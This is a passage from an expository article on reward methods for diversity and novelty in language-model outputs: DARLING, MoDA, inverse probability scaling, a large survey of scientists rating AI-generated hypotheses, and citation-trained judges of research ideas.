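Choosing a target is hard to avoid, even in a demonstration. Both targets used there gave neutral answers a share of zero, so training discouraged the balanced replies that many users would want. A target based on a population survey would keep an unpopular view rare, while equal shares would present a fringe position as half of informed opinion. Questions of fact shouldn't have a target, so somebody also has to decide which questions get one.

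The method also depends on the scale, because it protects only the positions that the developer thought to put on it. A funder might want a generator to devote a tenth of its research proposals to long shots, for example, but an AI judge would first need a definition of a long shot.

### Paying for variety

Other objectives don't name any views. They pay the generator for giving answers that differ from its other answers. Meta's DARLING, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced, multiplies two numbers:

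reward(y) = r(x, y) × D(y)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and D(y) is the share of the other answers in the same batch that differ from y in meaning, according to a trained classifier. Suppose the generator writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the word "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its D is 2/3, and the other two jokes each have a D of 1. A bug joke with a score of 0.9 then gets a reward of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 that one of the other jokes gets with a score of 0.7.

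In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test scored by an AI judge, from 31.9% to 48.7%, but reduced the number of distinct answers per question on another test from 5.28 to 2.08. DARLING reached a win rate of 55.2% with 5.49 distinct answers. The added variety therefore did not lower quality as AI judges assess it, and Li and colleagues think it may have helped the model find better answers during training.

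One of the paper's examples reflects less well on DARLING. A user asks for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the reasoning. The original 70B model replied "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each time with the long explanation the user had asked it to leave out.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward by how common an outcome is:

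reward(o) = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε)

In this formula, o is an outcome, p̂(o) is its share of the current batch of attempts, and ε is a floor that stops very rare outcomes from earning very large rewards. In the idealised version, which has no floor or KL penalty, the generator ends up producing each outcome in proportion to its reward. If the reward were an idea's share of the vote, an idea that lost 90 to 10 would appear one time in ten.

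The paper tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles where many hypotheses fit the evidence and the full list of valid ones is known. On cause-and-effect puzzles, the trained model found 43.9% of the valid hypotheses, compared with 16.0% after ordinary training. On puzzles about reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, it found 90.0%, compared with 31.6%. In a drug-design task, it found 1,580 different molecules above a demanding threshold, compared with 418 for an established method.

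Under proportional shares, bad answers can take up most of the output if they greatly outnumber good ones. With one excellent answer worth 1 and a thousand poor ones worth 0.01 each, the poor ones would take 91% of the output. According to the paper, greater diversity can preserve low-quality answers if the reward does not penalise them enough. The method also has to count outcomes, which is easy for molecules but much harder for essays, since no two essays are identical.

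*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that tries to keep bad answers out with a quality threshold. The same model answers each question six times under six system prompts that differ only in a number, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each answer then earns

reward(y) = a · quality(y) + b · gate(y) · distance(y) − penalties

The quality term rises with the reward model's score, up to a limit. The gate is 1 if that score reaches a threshold based on five answers from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The distance is the embedding distance from y to the most similar of the other five answers, so an answer gets little reward if it resembles even one of them. The penalties apply to answers that are too long, switch language or mention the role. A user who leaves out the role number gets the model's ordinary single answer.

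After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, up from 18. The average distance between its answers to open-ended questions from Infinity-Chat rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Its average accuracy on seven ability tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. The gate was essential because when the researchers rewarded diversity alone, the model gave the most varied answers of any version, but its accuracy collapsed with the role prompts.

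### Variety that the measures miss

A generator can score well on these measures and still repeat itself. In another example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the task is to name a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model gave a perfectly good answer, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

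*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found that the diversity of stories' emotional arcs and opening types still collapsed in models trained with methods meant to preserve it. A story about a baker and one about an astronaut may have very different embeddings even if both open with the weather and end in a tearful reunion. The paper tentatively attributes the collapse to implicit preferences in the reward for certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies. If so, a bonus for different wording or subject matter would not remove those preferences.

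*Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes the related criticism that measures based on repeated words or embeddings don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. Diversity measures can also disagree. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), stories from trained models became more similar in meaning according to embedding measures but still made logically distinct claims.

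An alternative is to choose the properties before measuring variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label eight features of each story, including its location, genre, narrative structure and main character's name, and measured how varied the labels were. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger models fine-tuned to follow instructions generally wrote less varied ones, apparently because they matched their narrow set of example answers more closely. Asking for several stories at once increased variety but did not close the gap.

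Their remedy preserves variety without rewarding the model for being different. During the first stage of training, the model learns to write a short list of features before each text. During fine-tuning, it learns to write a good answer for a given list, but the developers switch off learning on the list, so the choice of features stays as varied as in the original training text. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the fine-tuned model and the base model. The choice of which features to list still matters, because a list that covers topic, action and characters protects variety in those but perhaps not in how a story feels.

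### Different answers and good answers

Variety bonuses help produce unusual ideas, but they don't measure whether an idea is good. DARLING's D and MoDA's distance depend only on what else the generator wrote in the same batch, so a good proposal and a bad one get the same bonus if they are equally unlike the rest.

The reward model has to supply any judgement of merit. An idea that raters rejected will probably score below MoDA's threshold and earn nothing for being different, as with the earlier remedy that boosts rare answers only above a quality threshold. A developer could lower the threshold until the idea passes, but every bad idea with the same score would pass too.

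A variety bonus can work against an outvoted answer that is correct. Suppose a generator trained with DARLING is asked for Pennsylvania's capital eight times and answers Harrisburg seven times and Philadelphia once. Each Harrisburg answer differs from only one of the other seven, so its score shrinks to a seventh. If the reward model gives Harrisburg 1 and Philadelphia 0.2, each Harrisburg answer ends up with 0.14, while the Philadelphia answer keeps its 0.2 because it differs from all seven others. The generator would learn to give the wrong answer more often.

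*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* supports considering quality before variety. It counted only outputs that met a quality threshold, on tasks that needed no human judge. By that count, preference-tuned models were more varied than base models, even though their wording was less varied, because more of their outputs met the threshold. Much of a base model's extra variety is unusable text. But if the standard used to set a threshold is unfair to unusual ideas, the threshold will be too. HypoSpace uses a complete list of valid hypotheses, so raters don't decide which answers count.

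Research proposals have no such list. *Forty Shades of Blue* includes a test called PreScience, in which a model reads earlier papers and writes the title and abstract of a possible next one. The table gives the benchmark's own quality score and the average embedding distance between proposals. The researchers trained DARLING twice, once on MoDA's questions and once on questions like those DARLING's inventors had used.

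| Version of Qwen3-8B | Distance between proposals | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| MoDA | 0.176 | 3.96 |
| DARLING, its inventors' kind of questions | 0.192 | 4.03 |
| DARLING, MoDA's questions | 0.541 | 2.33 |

Every method made the proposals more varied but worse, and the version with by far the most varied proposals also had by far the worst.

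## Thousands of scientists judge AI-generated hypotheses

Working scientists are the obvious source of quality scores for research proposals. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists who had recently published papers to rate hypotheses that language models had generated about the scientists' own research questions. The scientists rated each hypothesis's novelty separately from their willingness to pursue it, so their answers show how much novelty counts towards experts' approval and what a model trained on that approval would learn.

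### Five hypotheses for each author

The team collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model summarised each preprint's background and open question, leaving out the preprint's answer. Twenty-six other models then proposed hypotheses from such summaries. One question was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria lengthen or shorten the lives of fruit flies. The preprint's answer was that the effect depends on how much protein the flies eat. OpenAI's o4-mini suggested that the bacteria shorten life by speeding up damage to the gut lining.

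Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and had to pass a short test on the rating criteria. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (how easily someone could test it) and the probability that it was true. After seeing all five, they rated how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper, from 1 to 7. The response rate was low, with 6,749 of the 112,101 invited scientists taking part, but those who answered closely resembled those who didn't in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI. The 25,139 complete sets of ratings came from 5,259 of the participants.

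Normally only one person rated each hypothesis, so the study can show which qualities scientists reward, but not which particular hypotheses most scientists would reject.

### What the scientists rewarded

Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same scientist's average, so that harsh and lenient raters counted alike. Their statistical model links differences in willingness to differences in the other ratings:

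willingness = 0.31 · probability + 0.13 · feasibility + 0.12 · novelty + 1.28 · similarity

Every quantity here is a difference from the scientist's own average. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the AI-generated hypothesis and the hypotheses in the scientist's own paper.

Between two hypotheses that seemed equally probable and feasible, the scientists tended to prefer the more novel one. But their willingness rose about two and a half times as much with an extra point of probability as with an extra point of novelty.

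The scientists also favoured hypotheses close to their own. Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single correlate of willingness, but the size of its coefficient depends on the unit. The coefficient of 1.28 is for a full unit of cosine similarity, which is a huge difference. A difference of 0.1 adds only 0.13, about as much as one more point of novelty. With a different embedding model, the coefficient was 7.9, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its rank as the strongest correlate. Scientists also rated hypotheses like their own as more probable and more feasible, though less novel. Similarity therefore helped a hypothesis both through its probability and feasibility ratings and separately from them.

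Some of this may be sound judgement. Scientists usually believe their own hypotheses for a reason, and they have the equipment and skills to test similar ones. A scientist choosing how to spend the next two years has good reason to prefer a hypothesis that will probably hold up, while a funder awarding a hundred grants can accept more failures. The survey asked scientists what they would study themselves, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if asked to judge as reviewers.

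Willingness also depended on factors unrelated to the hypothesis. Scientists at the top of their field's citation ranking were 0.16 points less willing than those at the bottom to pursue hypotheses they rated the same way. Seniority had no clear effect on their ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability. Each additional point of rated probability was associated with 0.27 more points of willingness in the social sciences and 0.33 more in biology and medicine. Together, the measured factors explained about 40% of the variation in willingness.

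Everyone in the survey knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have lowered the ratings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people saw identical paintings labelled as the work of a human or an AI. They rated the paintings lower when the label said AI, even for novelty. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites another experiment in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned their source.

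Knowing that a hypothesis came from AI wouldn't affect comparisons between one scientist's five ratings if it lowered each rating by a point, but it would distort them if scientists gave AI the benefit of the doubt on ordinary hypotheses and dismissed its strange ones as mistakes. Bao and colleagues accept that their design can't separate a reaction to the hypothesis from a reaction to its source. They suggest repeating the comparison with independent experts who don't know where each hypothesis came from.

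### Training on overall willingness

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on willingness alone, and the model learns exactly the weights above. It then scores two equally feasible ideas. Idea A has a novelty of 8 and a probability of 4, while idea B has a novelty of 4 and a probability of 7.

A: 0.12 × 8 + 0.31 × 4 = 2.20

B: 0.12 × 4 + 0.31 × 7 = 2.65

B scores 0.45 higher than A. Raising A's novelty to the maximum of 9 would add only 0.12 to its score, too little to make up for the difference in probability. If the base model proposes the two ideas equally often, a generator trained on these scores with β = 0.1 proposes B about 90 times as often as A.

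Such a reward model would still give some credit for novelty, but not much. The training data also wouldn't show why a scientist was more willing to pursue B than A. A might have seemed unoriginal, unlikely or just too far from that scientist's own work. Pooling judgments from thousands of scientists might dilute each one's attachment to a particular theory, but it would probably still favour hypotheses close to what many people already work on.

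### When the suggestions are varied and the choices are not

Models that answered directly tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper, much as in the study of 70 chatbots. But reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, proposed hypotheses about as varied as the human authors' own. Bao and colleagues point out that research could still become narrower if scientists keep picking the probable and familiar suggestions from a varied list.

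Both kinds of model neglected the *null hypothesis*, the idea that an expected effect is absent. Google's Gemma 3 12B did propose one for the fruit flies, suggesting that gut bacteria make no difference to lifespan once all the flies take in the same nutrients, but this was rare. In a sample of 10,000 papers, authors had proposed a null hypothesis in 1.0%, while no model tested on that sample did so for more than 0.33%.

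Feedback training may not be the main reason models propose few null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues compared three base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found no consistent pattern. The trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses, but the trained OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. The researchers suggest that the original training text may also contribute, since journals publish few null results.

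### AI judges in the middle of the scale

Bao and colleagues also had three AI judges rate the hypotheses using the scientists' criteria. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' was at most 0.35, even when the prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses.

The AI judges' ratings also clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists often gave very high or very low ratings. Telling the AI judges to give clearly poor hypotheses a 1 and clearly excellent ones a 9 barely changed this. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies that found AI judges avoiding extremes on other tasks.

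Bunching alone doesn't explain the weak correlation, because the correlation would stay the same if a judge moved every score halfway towards the middle. The judges must also have put the hypotheses in a different order. But bunching still causes a problem in training, because an idea that the base model rarely proposes stays rare if it only scores the same as the alternatives.

In another test, judges rated human and AI hypotheses for 5,000 research questions. The two sets of hypotheses got similar scores for feasibility and probability, but their novelty scores differed.

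| Judge | Novelty of AI hypotheses | Novelty of authors' hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 4.4 |

This could mean that AI judges favour AI writing, but the hypotheses may also have differed. The Decoder's *AI generated research ideas are more novel but there is a catch* reports on a 2024 experiment in which more than 100 language-processing researchers also found AI ideas more novel than human ones, though perhaps slightly less feasible. Bao and colleagues prompted the models to be creative and propose untested ideas, while the human authors had simply written their papers. The judges also assessed novelty against a summary drawn from each paper's introduction, which leads up to the authors' hypothesis and may make it look less surprising. Bao and colleagues treat the scores as evidence about the judges, not as proof that the AI hypotheses were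 more novel.

The 0.35 is also an outdated limit on what AI judges can do. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared AI judges with two experts on 50 research proposals. The best three AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, and the experts correlated with each other at 0.56.

Better models explain only part of the improvement. An average of two experts is easier to predict than one expert, because some of their quirks cancel out. A judge that correlates at 0.59 with the average of the two experts in *IdeaScientist* would typically correlate at about 0.52 with either of them. It is fairer to compare 0.52 with 0.35, since Bao and colleagues usually had one rater per hypothesis. The 50 proposals were also full research plans, and a judge can do well on those partly by recognising which are clear and detailed.

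Agreement with experts is an odd goal for a model that judges ideas most experts reject. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on ten pairs of AI-written research reports, each judged by five experts, and the model's choice matched the majority's on eight. A model that matched the majority on all ten would have scored higher, but it would never have chosen a report that most of the experts rejected.

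### A separate score for each criterion

As an alternative to prompted judges, Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. It gives each hypothesis three scores, for novelty, feasibility and probability, and it doesn't predict willingness at all. They started from Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. For each pair and each criterion, training reduces

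−log σ(d − λm)

Here d is the reward model's score for the hypothesis the scientist rated higher minus its score for the other, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, λ sets how much that gap counts, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). With λ at zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry training described earlier. With a larger λ, the reward model has to score two hypotheses further apart when the scientist rated them further apart, so training makes some use of how strongly the scientist preferred one. A positive λ helped in biology and the social sciences, but zero worked best in medicine.

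The table shows how often each judge picked the hypothesis the scientist rated higher, on pairs held out from training. The first three rows cover all fields together.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini, rating each hypothesis | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
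| Trained on all fields, tested on biology | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Trained and tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained and tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Skywork scored highly on a standard test of reward models, but it did no better than guessing on scientific novelty. When o4-mini rated hypotheses one at a time, it did worse than guessing on two criteria, apparently because it often gave both hypotheses in a pair the same score and the test had no ties. It did better when asked to choose between the two, but the AI judges' choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

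Simple measures of unusual text were also poor substitutes. One measure used four base models to score how improbable a hypothesis was, given the background. The four models' scores were largely consistent with one another, but their average had almost no correlation with the scientists' novelty ratings. Bonuses for improbable text therefore may not reward what experts consider novel, since they can favor an old idea in odd wording over a new one in predictable wording.

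The three criteria were not interchangeable. Across the four fields, reward models trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis in just 41% to 49% of pairs.

### Why 69% against 61% is a loose comparison

Bao and colleagues point out that their reward models do better than the 61% agreement they measured between human reviewers. That figure comes from 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science. For example, they counted how often the second listed reviewers ranked a pair of papers the same way as the first listed reviewers.

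The two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers. If the better paper went to a harsh reviewer and the other to a lenient one, the weaker paper could score higher even if both reviewers agreed about which was better. In the hypothesis test, the same scientist rated both items. The reviewers also judged whole papers on overall merit, whereas the scientists judged short hypotheses on one criterion at a time.

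The reward model had another advantage, because its prompt included the rater's own hypotheses. Scientists tend to find hypotheses like their own less novel, so the model could get some pairs right by choosing the hypothesis further from the rater's work. A better comparison would be with a second expert in the same field who rated the same pairs after reading the first scientist's hypotheses. Without that comparison, the model's 69% accuracy shows that it can learn a good deal about how scientists perceive novelty, but not that it judges novelty better than a colleague would.

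A reward model that predicted the scientists' ratings perfectly would still only reproduce their perceptions. If most of them would give a true hypothesis a 2 for probability, the model would too. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models encode current taste and will need recalibrating as fields change. The title of *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) suggests that this change may come quickly.

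Separate scores can therefore help an idea that scientists recognise as novel but pass over because they give novelty little weight, though not an idea whose novelty or probability they misjudge.

### Choosing the weights

Separate scores let a developer combine the criteria differently from the raters. The table adds a far-fetched idea C, with a novelty of 9 and a probability of 1, to ideas A and B. All three have the same feasibility.

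| How the developer combines the scores | A (novelty 8, probability 4) | B (novelty 4, probability 7) | C (novelty 9, probability 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' weights | 2.20 | 2.65 | 1.39 |
| Equal weights | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Novelty counted twice | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Novelty × chance of being true | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Under equal weights, A scores higher than B. Only the developer's formula has changed, not the scientists' ratings of the two ideas. A scores higher whenever novelty's weight is more than three-quarters of probability's. The raters' own ratio was about two-fifths. In this sense, a model can learn from scientists what counts as novel and then give novelty more weight than they do.

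Giving novelty too much weight can reward hypotheses that are probably false. If novelty counts twice, C also beats B, even though C has a probability rating of 1, which the rating guide describes as incoherent or very likely to be false. One way to avoid this is to multiply novelty by the chance that the hypothesis is true. The guide defines a probability rating of 5 as an even chance, so if the scale is evenly spaced from impossible at 1 to certain at 9, A has a 37.5% chance of being true and B has a 75% chance. Multiplied by novelty, both score 3, and C scores zero. A funder who cares about novelty only when a hypothesis turns out to be true would then have no reason to prefer A to B. The ratings don't determine which formula to use, so somebody has to choose one.

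Other teams make that choice differently. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses one AI judge for originality and another, trained on citations, for likely impact. The originality judge agreed with human annotators in 72% of comparisons. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tell their AI judges not to mark an idea down just because it would be expensive to carry out, a common reason for rejecting ambitious proposals.

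Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, gave their idea generator adjustable controls for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. They trained a separate reward model for each criterion on conference papers and their reviews, using a language model to fill in scores the reviewers hadn't given. When they raised the novelty control from 1 to 4, the ideas' average novelty score rose from 6.4 to 7.3 and their average feasibility score fell from 6.1 to 4.9.

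A generator can also improve novelty and feasibility together. In another version, a small network adjusted the controls from sentence to sentence, so an idea could combine a bold method with a practical experiment plan. Human experts rated these ideas 5.7 for novelty and 6.4 for feasibility, compared with 5.2 and 5.7 for the same model without the controls.

But Li and colleagues trained that small network on a thousand generated ideas with overall scores above 8. Because the network learned its settings from ideas that had already won general approval, the overall score again determined how much novelty counted, even though the separate criteria were meant to replace it.

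## A judge of research trained on citations

The scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues rated untested hypotheses. Citations come later, from researchers who have had time to read a paper, try its method or build on its results. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations in place of raters, an approach they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. Their Scientific Judge model predicts which of two papers has more citations, and their Scientific Thinker model learns to propose ideas that the judge ranks highly. A paper that reviewers disliked can still collect citations, so this signal could in principle reward an idea that most raters reject.

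### 720,341 pairs of papers

Raw citation counts favour older papers and fields that cite heavily. Tong and colleagues therefore took 2.1 million papers that had appeared on arXiv, a site for preprints, by the end of 2024, and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. With c₁ as the larger citation count and c₂ as the smaller, they kept a pair only if

c₁ − c₂ ≥ 8 and (c₁ − c₂)/c₁ ≥ 0.3

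A pair of papers with 20 and 12 citations passes the filter, but a pair with 100 and 80 fails because the gap is only 20% of the larger count. The filter left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and an attempt earns 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. Training then weights each attempt by

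(its reward − the average of the eight rewards) / their standard deviation

If six of the eight attempts are right, each right one gets about +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the two wrong attempts together count as much as the six right ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the judge learns nothing from the pair. Once a pair has qualified, the size of its citation gap has no effect.

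### Recall and foresight

The main test used 1,000 pairs with wider gaps. The two citation counts in each pair differed by at least 32 and by at least half the larger count. The judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to be right both times to be scored as correct. The table gives the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 judge, which has 30 billion parameters, before and after training.

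| Test | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance, but matching it is still a good result for an open model of this size. Some smaller judges improved far more, with the smallest going from 5.3% to 61.9%. Part of their gain probably came from learning to ignore the order of the papers, since a judge that always picks the first paper scores zero under the swapped-order rule.

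The judge may remember which older papers became famous. In one published example, it correctly chose the paper that introduced the software library Open3D, arguing that the library already had over 10,000 citations. The papers from 2025 are a better test of foresight. On those from September to December, which appeared after the release of the Qwen3 base models, training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%.

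Some of what the judge learned also carries over between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained a version on computer science alone, its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics.

They then tested whether prestige or topic could explain the judge's success. To control for famous authors and universities, they built 541 pairs of papers by the same computer scientist, from the same quarter and subfield. To control for topic, they built 245 pairs with similar embeddings. Training improved both Qwen3 judges on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so prestige and broad topic can't explain all of the improvement. The topic matching was fairly loose, with a median cosine similarity of 0.75, and two abstracts can be that similar while addressing problems of very different popularity.

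A stricter test gave a much lower score. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced recent AI papers to anonymous outlines of the question, motivation, method and planned experiments, without the results. They paired outlines of papers on closely matched topics from the same three months. Scientific Judge picked the outline of the more cited paper 60.6% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. That was the best result among 23 existing judges, though GPT-5.5 was close behind at 58.8%.

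Xin and colleagues required about the same citation gap as Tong and colleagues, so the drop probably comes from the closer topics and the missing results. The reward model that Xin and colleagues trained on reviews, citations and artificial examples reached 72.4%, so an outline contains more information about future citations than Scientific Judge could use. This matters for generating ideas, because a new idea has no results yet.

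### Agreement with reviewers

The judge performed best at predicting which of two papers received higher review scores at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its choices largely matched the reviewers'. This supports the claim that it learned something broader than citation habits, but Tong and colleagues chose pairs on which agreement should be easy.

For each year, they dropped the half of papers with the least confident reviewers and the half whose reviewers disagreed most. They then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the remaining papers by average rating. The typical gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In one pair, reviewers gave the highest rating to a theoretical study of neural networks and the lowest to a method for building a list of positive and negative words in Amharic.

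The filter removed the papers most relevant to outvoted ideas, such as one that a single reviewer loved and two others wanted to reject. On the remaining pairs, a judge that backed a good paper against its reviewers would have scored lower. The 88.5% is therefore evidence of learned taste, but not of an ability to back what reviewers reject. Showing that ability would require a test on rejected papers that later proved influential.

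The judge may also have been asked a different question. In the published ICLR example, it reasons about which paper the conference would accept, not which would collect more citations. If the other pairs used the same question, the score measures how well the judge predicts reviewers' judgments when asked to. Its citation forecasts for the same papers might agree with the reviewers less often.

On closer pairs, Scientific Judge's agreement with reviewers falls almost to chance. Xin and colleagues paired accepted and rejected submissions from the same conference and research area, with average ratings at least half a point apart, and the judge picked the accepted one 51.6% of the time. Random guessing would also disagree with the reviewers on half the pairs, so the judge's disagreement isn't a sign that it can find good papers they missed.

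### A tournament of ideas

To train Scientific Thinker, Tong and colleagues gave it the titles and abstracts of 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. For each paper, it wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. A small version of Scientific Judge, with four billion parameters, compared every idea with each of the others, which takes 28 comparisons. The reward for an idea was its win rate:

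reward = number of the other seven ideas it beats / 7

Training then made the model more likely to write ideas like the winners, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The win rate is a small-scale Borda score, but the votes come from a model of the research community instead of a panel of raters.

Three AI models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the results by majority vote. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker won, with 200 starting papers in each column.

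| Opponent | Starting papers from January–July 2025 | Starting papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own base model | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 42.5% |

Before training, the base model had won only about 30% of its contests with the three larger rivals. Citations explain only part of this improvement. When Tong and colleagues ran the same tournament with a judge that had never trained on citations, the resulting model still beat its base 73.0% of the time on the earlier papers and 70.5% on the later ones. Training the judge on citations raised those win rates by 8.5 and 12.5 points, so most of the gain over 50% came from using an AI judge at all.

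Like the reward model, the final judges predicted which of two abstracts would have more citations. Their majority vote is correct for 84.4% of real pairs, which Tong and colleagues give as a reason to trust it. But real abstracts describe work that somebody did, whereas Scientific Thinker writes abstracts in the same style and invents the results. Its proposal for a financial model called MarketFlow includes the claim that the system "reduces reasoning errors compared to static models", although nobody had built it. A judge that learned to favor strong results in real abstracts will also favor invented ones, so the tournament may reward bolder claims as well as better ideas. Gu and colleagues rewrote ideas in plain language partly to prevent this.

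Nobody carried out any of the proposals, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not reflect their real impact. In *IdeaReward*, experts chose between ideas from people and ideas from language models. Scientific Judge agreed with them on only 20% of those pairs, far below the 50% that guessing would give. General reward models scored similarly low, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a bias towards AI-written text.

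### Citations as a slower vote

The best argument for citations is that people who cite an idea know more about it than reviewers or paid raters, who judge it before anyone has used it. Someone who cites it two years later may have run the code, repeated the experiment or watched a rival approach fail. In the camping example, counting citations is like asking the family again after the holiday.

Citation counts also add up support without subtracting opposition, so a committed minority can win on citations even when it would lose a pairwise vote. Suppose the ten supporters of the odd research idea, which earlier lost by 90 votes to 10, each write five papers that build on it, while thirty of the other ninety people each cite the ordinary idea once. The odd idea then wins by 50 citations to 30.

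Other records of a community's behaviour lack this advantage. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes models trained on publication records in eight disciplines. The training improved their judgement in all 24 combinations of model and field. But these records mainly show what editors and reviewers accepted, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn where those people were wrong.

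Some evidence suggests that departing from what a research community is pursuing is usually a mistake. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. When experts reviewed a selection without knowing the source, they rated the AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper lowest. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that such proposals were weaker, not overlooked opportunities, which is probably true of most of them. But the experts belong to the same community, and would also have given low marks to a good idea that their colleagues weren't ready for.

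### Citations as popularity

Voting works well when voters judge independently, but researchers influence one another's citations. They find papers through other papers' reference lists, search engines that rank by citations, and colleagues' recommendations, so an early lead in citations can grow for reasons unrelated to merit. A citation also counts the same whether it acknowledges an influence, makes a criticism or credits a useful tool.

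Scientific Judge's published reasoning suggests that it learned a lot about popularity. It correctly chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a system for extracting information from text, citing the report's "brand power, scope, and immediate impact". It chose a report on the Kimi k1.5 language model over a formally verified learning method because the report was in a "trending and highly competitive area". The written reasoning may not reveal what determined the answers, but these are sensible ways to predict citations.

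In one of its mistakes, the judge chose a paper with a new benchmark and a new method over an overview of YOLOv11, the latest version of a popular object-detection system, because the paper contained original work. The choice counted as wrong because the overview had more citations. Many scientists would have made the same choice, but training on such pairs would teach the judge to pick the more cited paper instead.

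The test on online attention also suggests that the judge may measure popularity. Altmetric scores count mentions in news reports, social media, policy documents and patents. A judge trained only on citations correctly predicted which paper had the higher score in 86.3% of pairs, slightly more than for citations. This doesn't prove that the judge measures popularity, because the two tests differ in difficulty and good work attracts attention too. But anyone who treats the judge's agreement with reviewers as a sign of taste should also explain its agreement with Altmetric scores.

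Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that the two papers in one of Tong and colleagues' pairs usually pursue different goals, so the judge can succeed by detecting a popular topic or an impressive result. Their reward model takes a research goal and an idea for achieving it, without results, and predicts which of five levels of citations per year the paper reached. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.

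When this reward model is used to train a generator, the competing ideas all serve the same goal, so the goal's popularity can't determine which idea wins. That is an improvement, but a fashionable method can still win because papers that used it were cited more.

### Papers recognised late

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A judge would have learned to pass over papers like his if it were trained on citation counts from 1880, and to favor them if it were trained on counts from 1910.

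Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact without any deadline, as

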